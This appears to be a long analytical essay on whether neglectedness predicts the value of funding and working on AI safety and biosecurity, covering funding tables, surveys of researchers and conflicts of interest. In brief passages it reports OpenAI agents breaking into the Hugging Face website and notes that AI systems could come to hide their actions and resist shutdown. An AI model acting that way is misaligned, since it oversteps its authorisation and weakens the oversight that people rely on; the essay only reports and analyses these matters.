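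Bakerlee used to urge great caution about such hazards and now thinks that he and others went too far. With little time left, secrecy does more harm than it used to, and openly available AI models may lead attackers to the most dangerous information anyway. He would like at least three journalists to cover engineered pandemics full-time, but he still discourages people from thinking up creative ways to kill everyone. Publicity is easiest to defend when well-meaning scientists are working towards something dangerous without realising it, as some were with mirror bacteria, and hardest to defend when it describes a method that only an attacker would use.

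One person's misjudgement can be enough to cause harm. *Managing risks while trying to do good* describes a hypothetical case in which someone publishes a dangerous idea after 20 others have decided that publishing it would do more harm than good. If each of the 21 had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one did so would be about 66%. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody, a pattern Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse.

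Failures in policy work can be harder to notice. Bakerlee warns that attempts to shape policy on mirror bacteria could backfire, and asks anyone interested to talk first to the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which helps coordinate the discussion between scientists and governments. 80,000 Hours thinks policy and strategy for transformative AI may be the riskiest area it recommends. The field's reputation isn't settled, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting groups with conflicting interests to cooperate. An official who hears one advocate exaggerate may refuse to meet another.

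### One careless person in a small field

If being one of ten people makes your good work count for more, it also makes your mistakes count for more. A small headcount can therefore help estimate the size of a person's effect, but not whether the effect is good. This is a central point of 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which Wiblin and Lempel first published in 2018.

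The damage often comes from first impressions. Early on, 80,000 Hours got some easy publicity by promoting "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It wasn't confident that this was the best path for most people and later said repeatedly that it wasn't, but many people still think it is the organisation's main advice. It also admits that announcing its plan to research careers delayed others in effective altruism who might have started something similar.

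A scandal can do much more damage. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning to give, and prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022. 80,000 Hours calls the collapse of FTX a huge setback for the reputation of every area he had claimed to want to help. Mistakes are less risky in global health because the field is large, most people accept it as legitimate, and its results are often measurable.

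As a field grows, each person has less influence on its reputation, but there are more people who might publish something dangerous. If each person has the same 5% chance of error, the probability that at least one publishes is 23% in a group of five and 40% in a group of ten. The harm from a published recipe is the same however many of the publisher's colleagues are careful.

The usual reply is that these risks are a reason to choose projects carefully, not to avoid the field. 80,000 Hours advises people to drop any option that might set the field back badly and pick the most promising of the rest. When every good option carries such a risk, it advises them to consult others in the field and to stop if a significant minority expects serious harm, but not merely because colleagues find the project unimpressive. It also recommends working in an area for at least one to three years before leading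 anything with high stakes.

This advice has drawbacks. A few nervous colleagues can block a good project, and years of preparation use up much of the remaining time if the deadline is close. But abstaining has a worse effect. 80,000 Hours expects its warnings to influence cautious people most, although they need them least, and if those people leave, careless people will make up a larger share of the field.

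Many useful projects carry little risk of this kind. Bakerlee wants someone to design a respirator that untrained people can make from things found in most American homes, and to test whether it cuts exposure to particles a thousandfold for four hours. A bad design would be dangerous if people relied on it, but testing can reveal the flaws before anyone publishes the instructions. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the instructions.

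## What low spending says about a problem

Other funders may have examined a neglected problem and found better uses for their money. If they were right, the next dollar may do no more good on the neglected problem than in a larger field. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum developed this objection with a simple model, in which the neglectedness argument can fail even though returns diminish, as the argument requires.

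### If other funders chose perfectly

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so spending *R* on a problem does *V* × ln(*R*) of good, where *V* is the problem's value (its importance and tractability combined). The next dollar then does *V*/*R* of good. A funder who wants to do the most good will move money from problems where *V*/*R* is low to problems where it is high, until it is equal everywhere. At that point, spending on each problem is proportional to its value.

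This funder divides $111 million among three problems whose values are 100, 10 and 1, spending $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on them respectively. The last problem is 100 times as neglected as the first, but another dollar does the same good on either. Someone who saw only the budgets and assumed the problems were equally valuable would expect a dollar to do 100 times as much good on the last problem as on the first.

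Under the logarithmic formula, the first dollar spent on any problem is enormously valuable, so the funder gives every problem something. If the first dollar can do only a limited amount of good, the funder gives nothing to the problems least worth funding, and those become the most neglected.

Donors as a whole don't behave like this, but one careful donor may come close when dividing money among the causes it supports. Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and biosecurity. If it has moved money between them until the last dollar does equal good in each, a small donor who shares its values and trusts its judgement has no reason to prefer biosecurity just because the field is smaller.

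### If value explains only part of the spending

Budgets also depend on fashion, habit and lobbying. Suppose a popular problem receives ten times as much money as an unpopular one of the same value.

| Problem | Value (*V*) | Popular? | Spending (*R*, $ million) | Marginal value (*V*/*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | yes | 100 | 0.1 |
| B | 10 | no | 10 | 1 |
| C | 1 | yes | 10 | 0.1 |
| D | 1 | no | 1 | 1 |

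Problem A gets 100 times as much money as problem D, and the next dollar does a tenth as much good in A as in D. If the budgets had nothing to do with value, the next dollar in A would do a hundredth as much good on average. So neglectedness again predicts marginal value, but more weakly than you would expect from the rate of diminishing returns.

If value and popularity vary independently and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then as a rough rule a field with a tenth of the money has, on average, 10^*f* times the marginal value, where *f* is the share of the variation in spending that has nothing to do with value. In the table *f* is one half, so a field with a hundredth of the money has, on average, 100^½ = 10 times the marginal value. With 160 people working on pathogens and 1,100 in AI safety, the pathogen field's advantage falls from a factor of 6.9 to 2.6 if *f* is one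 half, and to 1.6 if it is one quarter.

B and C have the same budget, but the next dollar does ten times as much good on B. In this example, popularity alone determines marginal value, so a donor who can find out why a problem is unpopular does better than one who ranks problems by budget. The forum writer recommends looking for problems that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good money would do there. The writer's main example is a difference in values. If you care about something that most funders ignore, you can expect it to be underfunded by your standards.

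### Estimating importance separately

People who use the ITN framework have an obvious defence, because they estimate importance and tractability as well as neglectedness. Someone who knew *V* exactly could divide it by *R* and ignore everyone else's reasons. But nobody knows *V* exactly. If *P* is your estimate of a problem's value and *u* is the amount by which the true value differs from it, the marginal value is

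(*P* + *u*) / *R*

If other funders know things that you don't, *u* will tend to be negative for problems that get little money. Suppose you give two problems a value of 5 each, and one gets $50 million a year while the other gets $5 million. By those estimates, the next dollar does ten times as much good on the less-funded problem. If you revise your estimates to 7 and 3 because of the gap in funding, it does only about four times as much.

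80,000 Hours gave different problems nearly the same tractability score, so a neglected problem almost automatically got a high total. If other funders are even partly informed, a better starting assumption is that more neglected problems are somewhat less tractable.

### Whether anyone has looked

One commenter replied that charity works poorly as a market. A share's low price usually reflects the judgment of many analysts who have examined the company, whereas a cause may lack funding because almost nobody has examined it. A donor who spends a month studying such a cause could become one of the best-informed people in the world on the subject.

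Suppose, for illustration, that half of all causes are worth funding, and that funders support 80% of the good causes they examine and 5% of the bad ones. If they have examined every cause, an unfunded one has only a 17% chance of being good. If they have examined one in ten, the chance is 48%, close to the 50% it was before you knew the cause was unfunded.

The same commenter wanted grant-makers to publish the ideas they had considered and turned down, as GiveWell does for charities, since this is the easiest way to tell a rejected cause from an unexamined one. Another warned that if donors keep testing unexamined causes and funding whichever has the best first result, they will fund several that merely got lucky. This is a particular problem for existential risks, where nobody can repeat the trial.

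The forum writer also found a weakness in defending neglectedness by calling other donors careless. Careless donors might miss good problems, but they might also leave organisations too small to have reached diminishing returns, which the neglectedness argument relies on. In a competitive market, a firm whose returns are still rising can expand, cut its prices and take customers from rivals, so firms grow until their returns diminish. Charities face this pressure only if their donors follow results. This doesn't refute the argument, because problems vary widely in difficulty, which is a separate reason to expect diminishing returns.

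Lack of attention was a much better explanation for low spending on AI risk in 2015 than it is now. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, and governments have held summits on AI safety. Funders who still don't support this work have at least heard of the problem, so their choice is now better evidence of what they think of it.

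### Reasons that suggest a mistake

Bostrom's point that safety is a global public good explains why a government might spend too little even if it judged the risk correctly. A country with 4% of the world's people gets about 4% of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe. If it considers only its own citizens, it will reject any project that costs more than 4% of what the project is worth to the world. Future people, who would also benefit, can't vote for the project. Spending that is low for these reasons is not evidence that the work does little good.

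These explanations are incomplete. Limiting climate change is also a global public good that mostly benefits future people, yet far more people work on it than on AI safety. And a government that saw a serious chance of losing its whole population would have enough reason to act just to protect people alive today. Many officials must therefore either doubt the risk or fail to act on it for some other reason.

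Spending is probably low partly because nobody has witnessed an existential catastrophe. That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody could have survived human extinction to report it. Bakerlee thinks people commonly give too little attention to catastrophes with a chance of roughly 0.1 to 10%, especially when most of the risk is more than a year away. US biodefence spending has grown only modestly since COVID-19, so even a precedent may not change much.

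Private donors don't answer to voters, but they may want credit. Christiano (2013), in *The efficiency of modern philanthropy*, argues that wanting approval leads philanthropists to choose projects that will look good afterwards. This puts projects at a disadvantage if they take a long time or their results are hard to measure. Preventing extinction has both problems, and its results are hard to measure because a success looks the same as a danger that never existed.

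For pathogens, Bakerlee has a more specific explanation, which is that neither public health nor biodefence fully took on the problem. Public health officials warned about pandemics for decades but mostly treated engineered threats as out of scope or a low priority. The biodefence community worried a lot about engineered weapons, especially those past state programmes had pursued, such as drug-resistant tularemia, but many of its members were reluctant to focus on threats that reach far beyond a military theatre. He has also found that many people in both fields haven't absorbed how much more powerful biotechnology has become since 2000, while the scientists closest to the advances tend not to think about security.

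If this is right, nobody considered working on the worst pandemics and decided against it, so the small number of people in the field can be taken almost at face value as a sign of neglect. But Bakerlee calls some of his evidence anecdotal. He also funds the field, which makes him likely to find its neglect unreasonable. A biodefence official might reply that focusing mainly on weapons that states had actually built was a sensible use of a limited budget.

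Inside AI companies, competition can hold back safety work even among people who take the risk seriously. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the companies were "locked in a race to get there first". Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic had earlier dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone. A company can therefore believe that the danger is large and still put most of its staff on other work. Some sceptics instead explain the warnings as a way to make AI look powerful, and worth investing in, shortly before Anthropic and OpenAI are expected to sell shares to the public.

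Officials may not be able to judge any of this. National security experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and depend on companies to tell them what AI can do, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Official neglect or sudden enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of how large the risk is.

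The public's small contribution is also hard to read as a judgement that the risk is small. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. People can say this in a poll without acting on it, so many of them may not believe it in any sense that would affect what they do. But few of them can have considered the risk and concluded that it was too small to be worth spending money on.

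### Reasons that suggest a judgement

Some informed people have considered the risk from AI and think it is tiny. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, puts it below the chance of an asteroid strike, or well under 1%. If he is right, the field of AI safety is small because the problem is less important than advocates think.

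Others think the danger is too distant to plan for. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes it impractical to plan around them. This is a claim about tractability, and it can hold even if the risk is large. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a milder position, recommending that policymakers and researchers spend most of their limited time on more urgent harms while making sure they understand the existential threat.

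The argument that the danger from AI is far off has weakened as AI has advanced. The 2026 International AI Safety Report still found that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would need to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. But research on these risks takes years to produce results, so it has to be under way before systems gain those abilities.

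Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, object that people who dismiss the risk don't consider how bad it would be to be wrong. They were answering an editorial in Nature that called for less talk of an AI doomsday and more of present harms. The objection works against someone who dismisses the risk only because they think it is probably nil. It has less force against LeCun, who gives a low probability, or against Noema's argument that we don't know how to help.

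### The 3% survey

In April 2026, Nature reported a survey in which about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. This initially looks like strong evidence that the people who know AI best think the risk is small.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those contacted. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people answered in their own words, and the team sorted their answers into topics. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

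The result shows that extinction was not the main worry of most of the researchers who replied. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that the share was about the same in universities and industry. But no other worry was the main one for most researchers either, since even the most common came up in only about a tenth of the answers.

The question doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of misinformation is almost certain could easily name misinformation. Similarly, only 1.3% named damage to the environment, but the rest may also think AI harms it.

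The share also depends on how the team sorted the answers, and Karanam, who sorted most of them, writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". The team put worries about alignment and control, which came up in 4.0% of answers, in a separate topic. Adding the topics for advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%, because some answers may fall under several of them. If a researcher feared that someone would use AI to design a pathogen, the team would probably have counted that answer under malicious use.

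Two other results in the survey are better evidence of respondents' judgement. 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them, which is hard to reconcile with a large chance of extinction. About 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't, so part of the disagreement is factual. The answers also date from 2024, when AI systems could do much less.

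### When surveys ask directly

Surveys about catastrophe get more alarming answers. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether an AI that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 64% found this very or somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, and a "major risk" need not mean extinction.

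The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used a stricter definition. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80%. Others said the chance was low and the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

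Direct questions have their own bias, because they introduce a scenario that the respondent may never have thought about. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in an earlier survey on extinction and regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Katja Grace, who led that survey, replied in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people should run at least one survey to find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

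People may not act on the probabilities they give, either. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* points out that if half of machine-learning researchers really believed their work had at least a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, you would expect them to sound far more worried. One reply was that such an estimate may not be a considered belief. A cautious person can estimate a probability when asked and still not trust the reasoning enough to change jobs over it.

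The people who do work on these risks are no more neutral, since many joined because they already thought the danger was large. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* drew its respondents from a summit on existential risk, and commenters objected that it missed several groups who also care about the problem, including academics. Averaging estimates only from people who work on AI safety would overstate the risk, but including everyone who publishes on AI would bring in many people who have never studied the question.

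A person who estimates the risk at 10%, and gives equal weight to a colleague who says 0.1%, ends up at about 5% with an ordinary average and 1% with a geometric one. Disagreement like this lowers the importance of AI safety by a factor of two to ten, but doesn't bring it close to zero. If you have already lowered your estimate because many experts are doubtful, you have no reason to lower it again because the same experts don't fund the work.

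### Values or facts

A reader can test any explanation for low spending by asking whether people who don't fund this work would do so if they shared either the advocate's values or the advocate's factual beliefs.

If funders who spend little on this work would support it once they shared its advocates' values, their low spending is no evidence against the work for someone who holds those values. One example is a finance ministry that counts only benefits to its own citizens. Another is a donor who accepts contractualism, a moral theory that compares the claims of individuals. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that such a donor would still choose malaria prevention, even after agreeing with the advocates about every risk.

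If sharing the facts would be enough to resolve a disagreement about spending, the weight an advocate gives the other side should depend on who is better informed. A health official who hasn't followed biotechnology since 2000 may not know what has become possible, so an advocate who has checked can give that official's budget little weight. LeCun understands AI and has known the arguments about its risks for years. When someone like him declines to support the work, an advocate has reason to lower their own estimate of the risk, even if they still disagree with him.

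Some people wouldn't change their minds in either case. Executives who already fear extinction share the advocate's values and view of the facts. They keep building because of their rivals, so their spending mostly reflects competition. Others might accept the advocate's values and evidence but refuse to act on any estimate without a track record behind it. An advocate has to answer them by defending the estimate, because the size of the field has no bearing on whether such estimates deserve trust.

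On this test, the small number of people working on pathogens should be discounted less than the small number working on AI, if Bakerlee's account is accurate. He describes professions that mostly never took up the question, whereas many people who doubt the danger from AI have considered it and know the technology well.

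## Whether money or people are now scarce

Spending on AI safety is changing so fast that last year's budget is a poor guide to how neglected the field is. Philanthropic funding will probably triple in 2026, while the number of people working in the field has tended to grow by about a fifth a year. If both figures are roughly right, an extra dollar does less good than it did in 2025, while an extra person may do more.

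### The money in 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund itself is on the list because it runs a website where donors fund projects. These are the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, with totals added.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
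| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
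| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

The total rises 3.3-fold, but it is rough. Some dollars are counted twice because funders give to each other. For example, BlueDot Impact, which trains people and makes small grants, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund doesn't think the double counting changes the overall picture. Two funders have no figure for 2025, and leaving them out of both years lowers the growth to 3.1-fold.

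Many of the entries are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing this year and Longview only repeated its 2025 giving, the total would still be about $1.46 billion, or 2.6 times the 2025 figure.

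Most of the growth comes from Coefficient Giving. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. Coefficient Giving itself wrote in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations). By its own figures, it committed $168 million to this work in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

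Not all of that money will reach grantees this year. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else, so the figure for AI probably includes multi-year commitments, like Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a safety research group.

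The table also leaves out spending by governments and companies. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of over £27 million, though companies and foundations pay for part of it. In the United States, a joint programme of two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. These sums don't change the total much, but they exclude what governments pay their own safety staff.

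AI companies may spend far more, but they rarely say how much. Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company has said, however, that 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of July.

### The donations that may follow

Much more money could come from owners of shares in AI companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic together hold about $370 billion in assets meant for philanthropy. If they paid out 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually, 20 times Manifund's total for AI safety in 2026. Berger gave a similar figure of $40 billion a year in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion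 philanthropy boom*, but The Next Web points out that this is essentially Ransohoff's estimate again, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that valuation, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also matches shares that its employees donate and is putting 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Together with the founders' pledges, these come to roughly 20% of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, which would be about $300 billion.

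Work on existential risk will get only part of this money. The new fund's stated interests include helping workers who lose out to AI, and many of the charities preparing for donations work on poverty or animal welfare. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety each year, that would still be $3.7 billion, twice the expected total for 2026. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Ben Morton Wright, an adviser to wealthy donors, said in the Spear's article *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* that he saw no hard evidence yet of billions being committed to big problems.

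The amounts also depend on share prices. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the founders' pledges were worth $37.8 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The pledges tripled in value in nine months and could fall as quickly. In the weeks before the listing, investors' estimates of a fair valuation ranged from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The founders' pledges would be worth $82 billion at the low end of that range and $149 billion at the high end.

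A larger fall wouldn't be unusual. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the biggest listings ever, in which more than half the companies lost at least 50% of their value at some point in the first year. If Anthropic lost half its value, the founders' pledges would be worth $56 billion. If 10% of that were paid out each year and a tenth of the payout went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as all the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. That would no longer transform the field.

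### Conflicts of interest

People who own shares in an AI company lose money if regulators slow it down. They may still want strict regulation, but the researchers and campaigners they pay have a reason not to test whether they do. This matters most for groups that investigate the companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July 2026, a Redwood researcher and two colleagues from another group spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating. Redwood depended on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from Facebook shares. The next wave of donations would come from shares in the companies under investigation. The Next Web adds that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking on AI companies would shrink, perhaps just when the checks were most needed.

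Some funders have tried to separate themselves from the AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit personally. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it now gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees work on. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

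Donors who sell their shares early remove most of the financial conflict and protect their donations from a fall in the share price. Personal ties are harder to remove. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Some of the journalism about these ties depends on the same donors, since Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

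Critics believe the money funds a campaign to manufacture fear of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology, has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. Fortune (2025) reports her estimate that a few donors linked to effective altruism had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI did not arise on its own.

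Her total is plausible, since Manifund's own database records $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in grants going back to 2007. A larger estimate from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, is harder to accept. The group says the network has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in pledges. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes these figures and calls the coverage deceptive. The $37.8 billion is exactly what Transformer calculated in February for the Anthropic founders' pledges. The group apparently counted all of it as money for warning about AI, although the founders could spend most of it on malaria.

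These totals make it harder to describe AI safety as a cause that funders have overlooked. They do not show that the warnings are wrong or that the money created the public's distrust.

### When money grows faster than people

Money and people are complements, which means that having more of one makes the other more useful. The model that a commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggested multiplies them and takes the square root:

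output = √(money × people)

In this model, output doubles if money and people both double, but rises by 41% if only money doubles. The value of one more dollar is proportional to √(people ÷ money), and the value of one more person to √(money ÷ people).

Suppose money grows 3.27-fold, the increase in Manifund's table before rounding, and the number of people grows by 21%, McAleese's past trend for technical staff. The value of an additional dollar then falls by 39%, and the value of an additional person rises by 64%. The staffing trend may not have held in 2026. The table shows how much the results depend on the assumptions.

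| Assumptions | Value of one more dollar | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Money grows 3.27-fold, people by 21% | falls 39% | rises 64% |
| Money grows 3.27-fold, people by 35% | falls 36% | rises 56% |
| Money grows 2.6-fold, people by 21% | falls 32% | rises 46% |
| Same growth as the top row, but each doubling of output brings the same progress | falls 69% | falls 17% |

The bottom row uses logarithmic returns, which reverse the result for people because the whole field has become more crowded. So we can't conclude from the funding figures alone that a new person does more good now than in 2025.

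But with the growth in the top row, a person becomes 2.7 times as valuable relative to a dollar whichever returns you assume. Someone who thought in 2025 that a year of their work was worth as much as a $200,000 donation should, on this model, now put it at about $540,000. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants more than doubled between 2025 and the first part of 2026. By the same reasoning, if the number of biosecurity specialists stayed near 160, each became more than twice as valuable relative to a dollar.

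The square root is a middle assumption. If every project needed a fixed team and budget, extra money would be useless once no more teams were available. If money could easily replace people, for instance by paying for computing power, the balance would shift much less. At $200,000 a year per worker, $1.85 billion would pay for 9,250 people for a year. That is at least three times the likely size of the field, and companies and governments already employ many of the people in it. Much of the new money must therefore pay for later years, computing power, or people who haven't joined yet.

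### What happens when funders try to spend more

A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money or staff it can put to good use within a given time. The leaders of the field who met at a summit on existential risk in early 2026 thought this capacity was low for money. In their memos, they broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not funding, was holding AI safety back. The survey taken before the summit had no direct question about this, so it is unclear how many would have disagreed. One respondent wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and complained that most fellowships serve as internships for the AI companies.

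There is better evidence for a shortage of grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety. If they had to direct all $1.85 billion, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million a year. Manifund's bulletin lists about 140 full-time staff at the funders in its table, but that count includes operations and communications staff.

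Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Its staff judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If they are right, good projects had been going unfunded because there were too few people to assess them. But the staff were evaluating their own grants, and it will take years to learn how the newer ones turn out.

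*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* also explains that staff at Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals because they needed the time to find founders for projects nobody had proposed. Finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications. FAR.AI, a research organisation with $12 million to give to other researchers, considers only people whom experts have nominated, citing "limited evaluation capacity" on its *Grantmaking* page. New funders also hire staff from existing ones. The OpenAI Foundation recruited the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme in July, and by November Schmidt Sciences still hadn't announced the winners of three calls for proposals that had closed between May and August.

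Vacancies are less clear evidence. In mid-October, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles, and according to Manifund, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis had none either. A funder with no openings may still need staff but lack the managers to train them, or it may have just finished hiring. Still, someone who wants to become a grantmaker can't assume that a job is available.

Part-time work may relieve some of the shortage. Lightcone Commons, which started in July, uses 15 part-time evaluators and pays them 2% of what funders give through it, or about $900,000 on a round of $45 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can quickly approve small grants.

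Founders seem to be scarcer still. In September Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organisations, with a list of the ones it wants. It offers $200,000 to $2 million for an early idea, $2 million to $20 million for a young organisation, and $20 million to $200 million or more for one ready to expand. A funder rarely offers that much for organisations that don't exist yet unless it has run short of existing ones to fund. BlueDot has a similar list of ten projects it wants someone to take on, all in biosecurity.

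Existing organisations can absorb some of the money. FAR.AI received over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025 and planned a significant expansion, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). BlueDot's chief executive says it grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and will grow to about 50 within a year. At that rate, most employees will be new and need training.

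Money can also bring in people directly. BlueDot has given 95 people grants to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, at an average of about $59,500 each. At that price, $100 million would pay for nearly 1,700 career changes, more than the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Finding mentors for them would be harder. If each mentor took four fellows at a time, three times a year, the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships in 2026 would need about 170 to 210 mentors. That is around a third of the technical researchers McAleese found, most of whom have their own research to do.

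Even now, some applicants are short of money. Grantmaking.ai, a small fund run by Manifund, received 581 applications for a pool of $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the money went to 33 projects. A fund for corrigibility research, which aims to build AI systems that accept correction, supported eight of more than 100 applicants. Most of the rejected applications may have deserved it, but a large funder that is short of staff has good reason to prefer one grant of $20 million to a thousand of $20,000, so newcomers can struggle to get money even when the field has plenty.

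Political work may be another exception. The survey's respondents mostly wanted more resources for advocacy and policy, and only 15% chose technical research as one of their three priorities. But private foundations can't legally pay for election campaigns, and Anthropic has ruled out using its new fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Extra billions for research would therefore do little for campaign groups that can't accept the money.

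### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can already do some safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine copies of its Claude model carried out a safety research project. The copies proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

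The copies achieved less per hour than the two people, since they worked about ten times as many hours, but they cost less for each percentage point of the gap. Two people at $200,000 a year each cost about $7,700 a week, or $330 per percentage point, compared with $190 for the copies. The copies ran in parallel, so they could finish in less than four days.

This was a favourable case because the task had a score, so the copies could try many ideas and keep whatever raised it. Nobody has a score for how sound a safety argument is, or for which problem deserves attention next. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

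People may still limit how fast research can go. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole job. If people still have to do a fifth of a research project, doing the rest instantly would make the project only five times as fast. A field of 1,100 people could then do the work of 5,500 with no change in its headcount.

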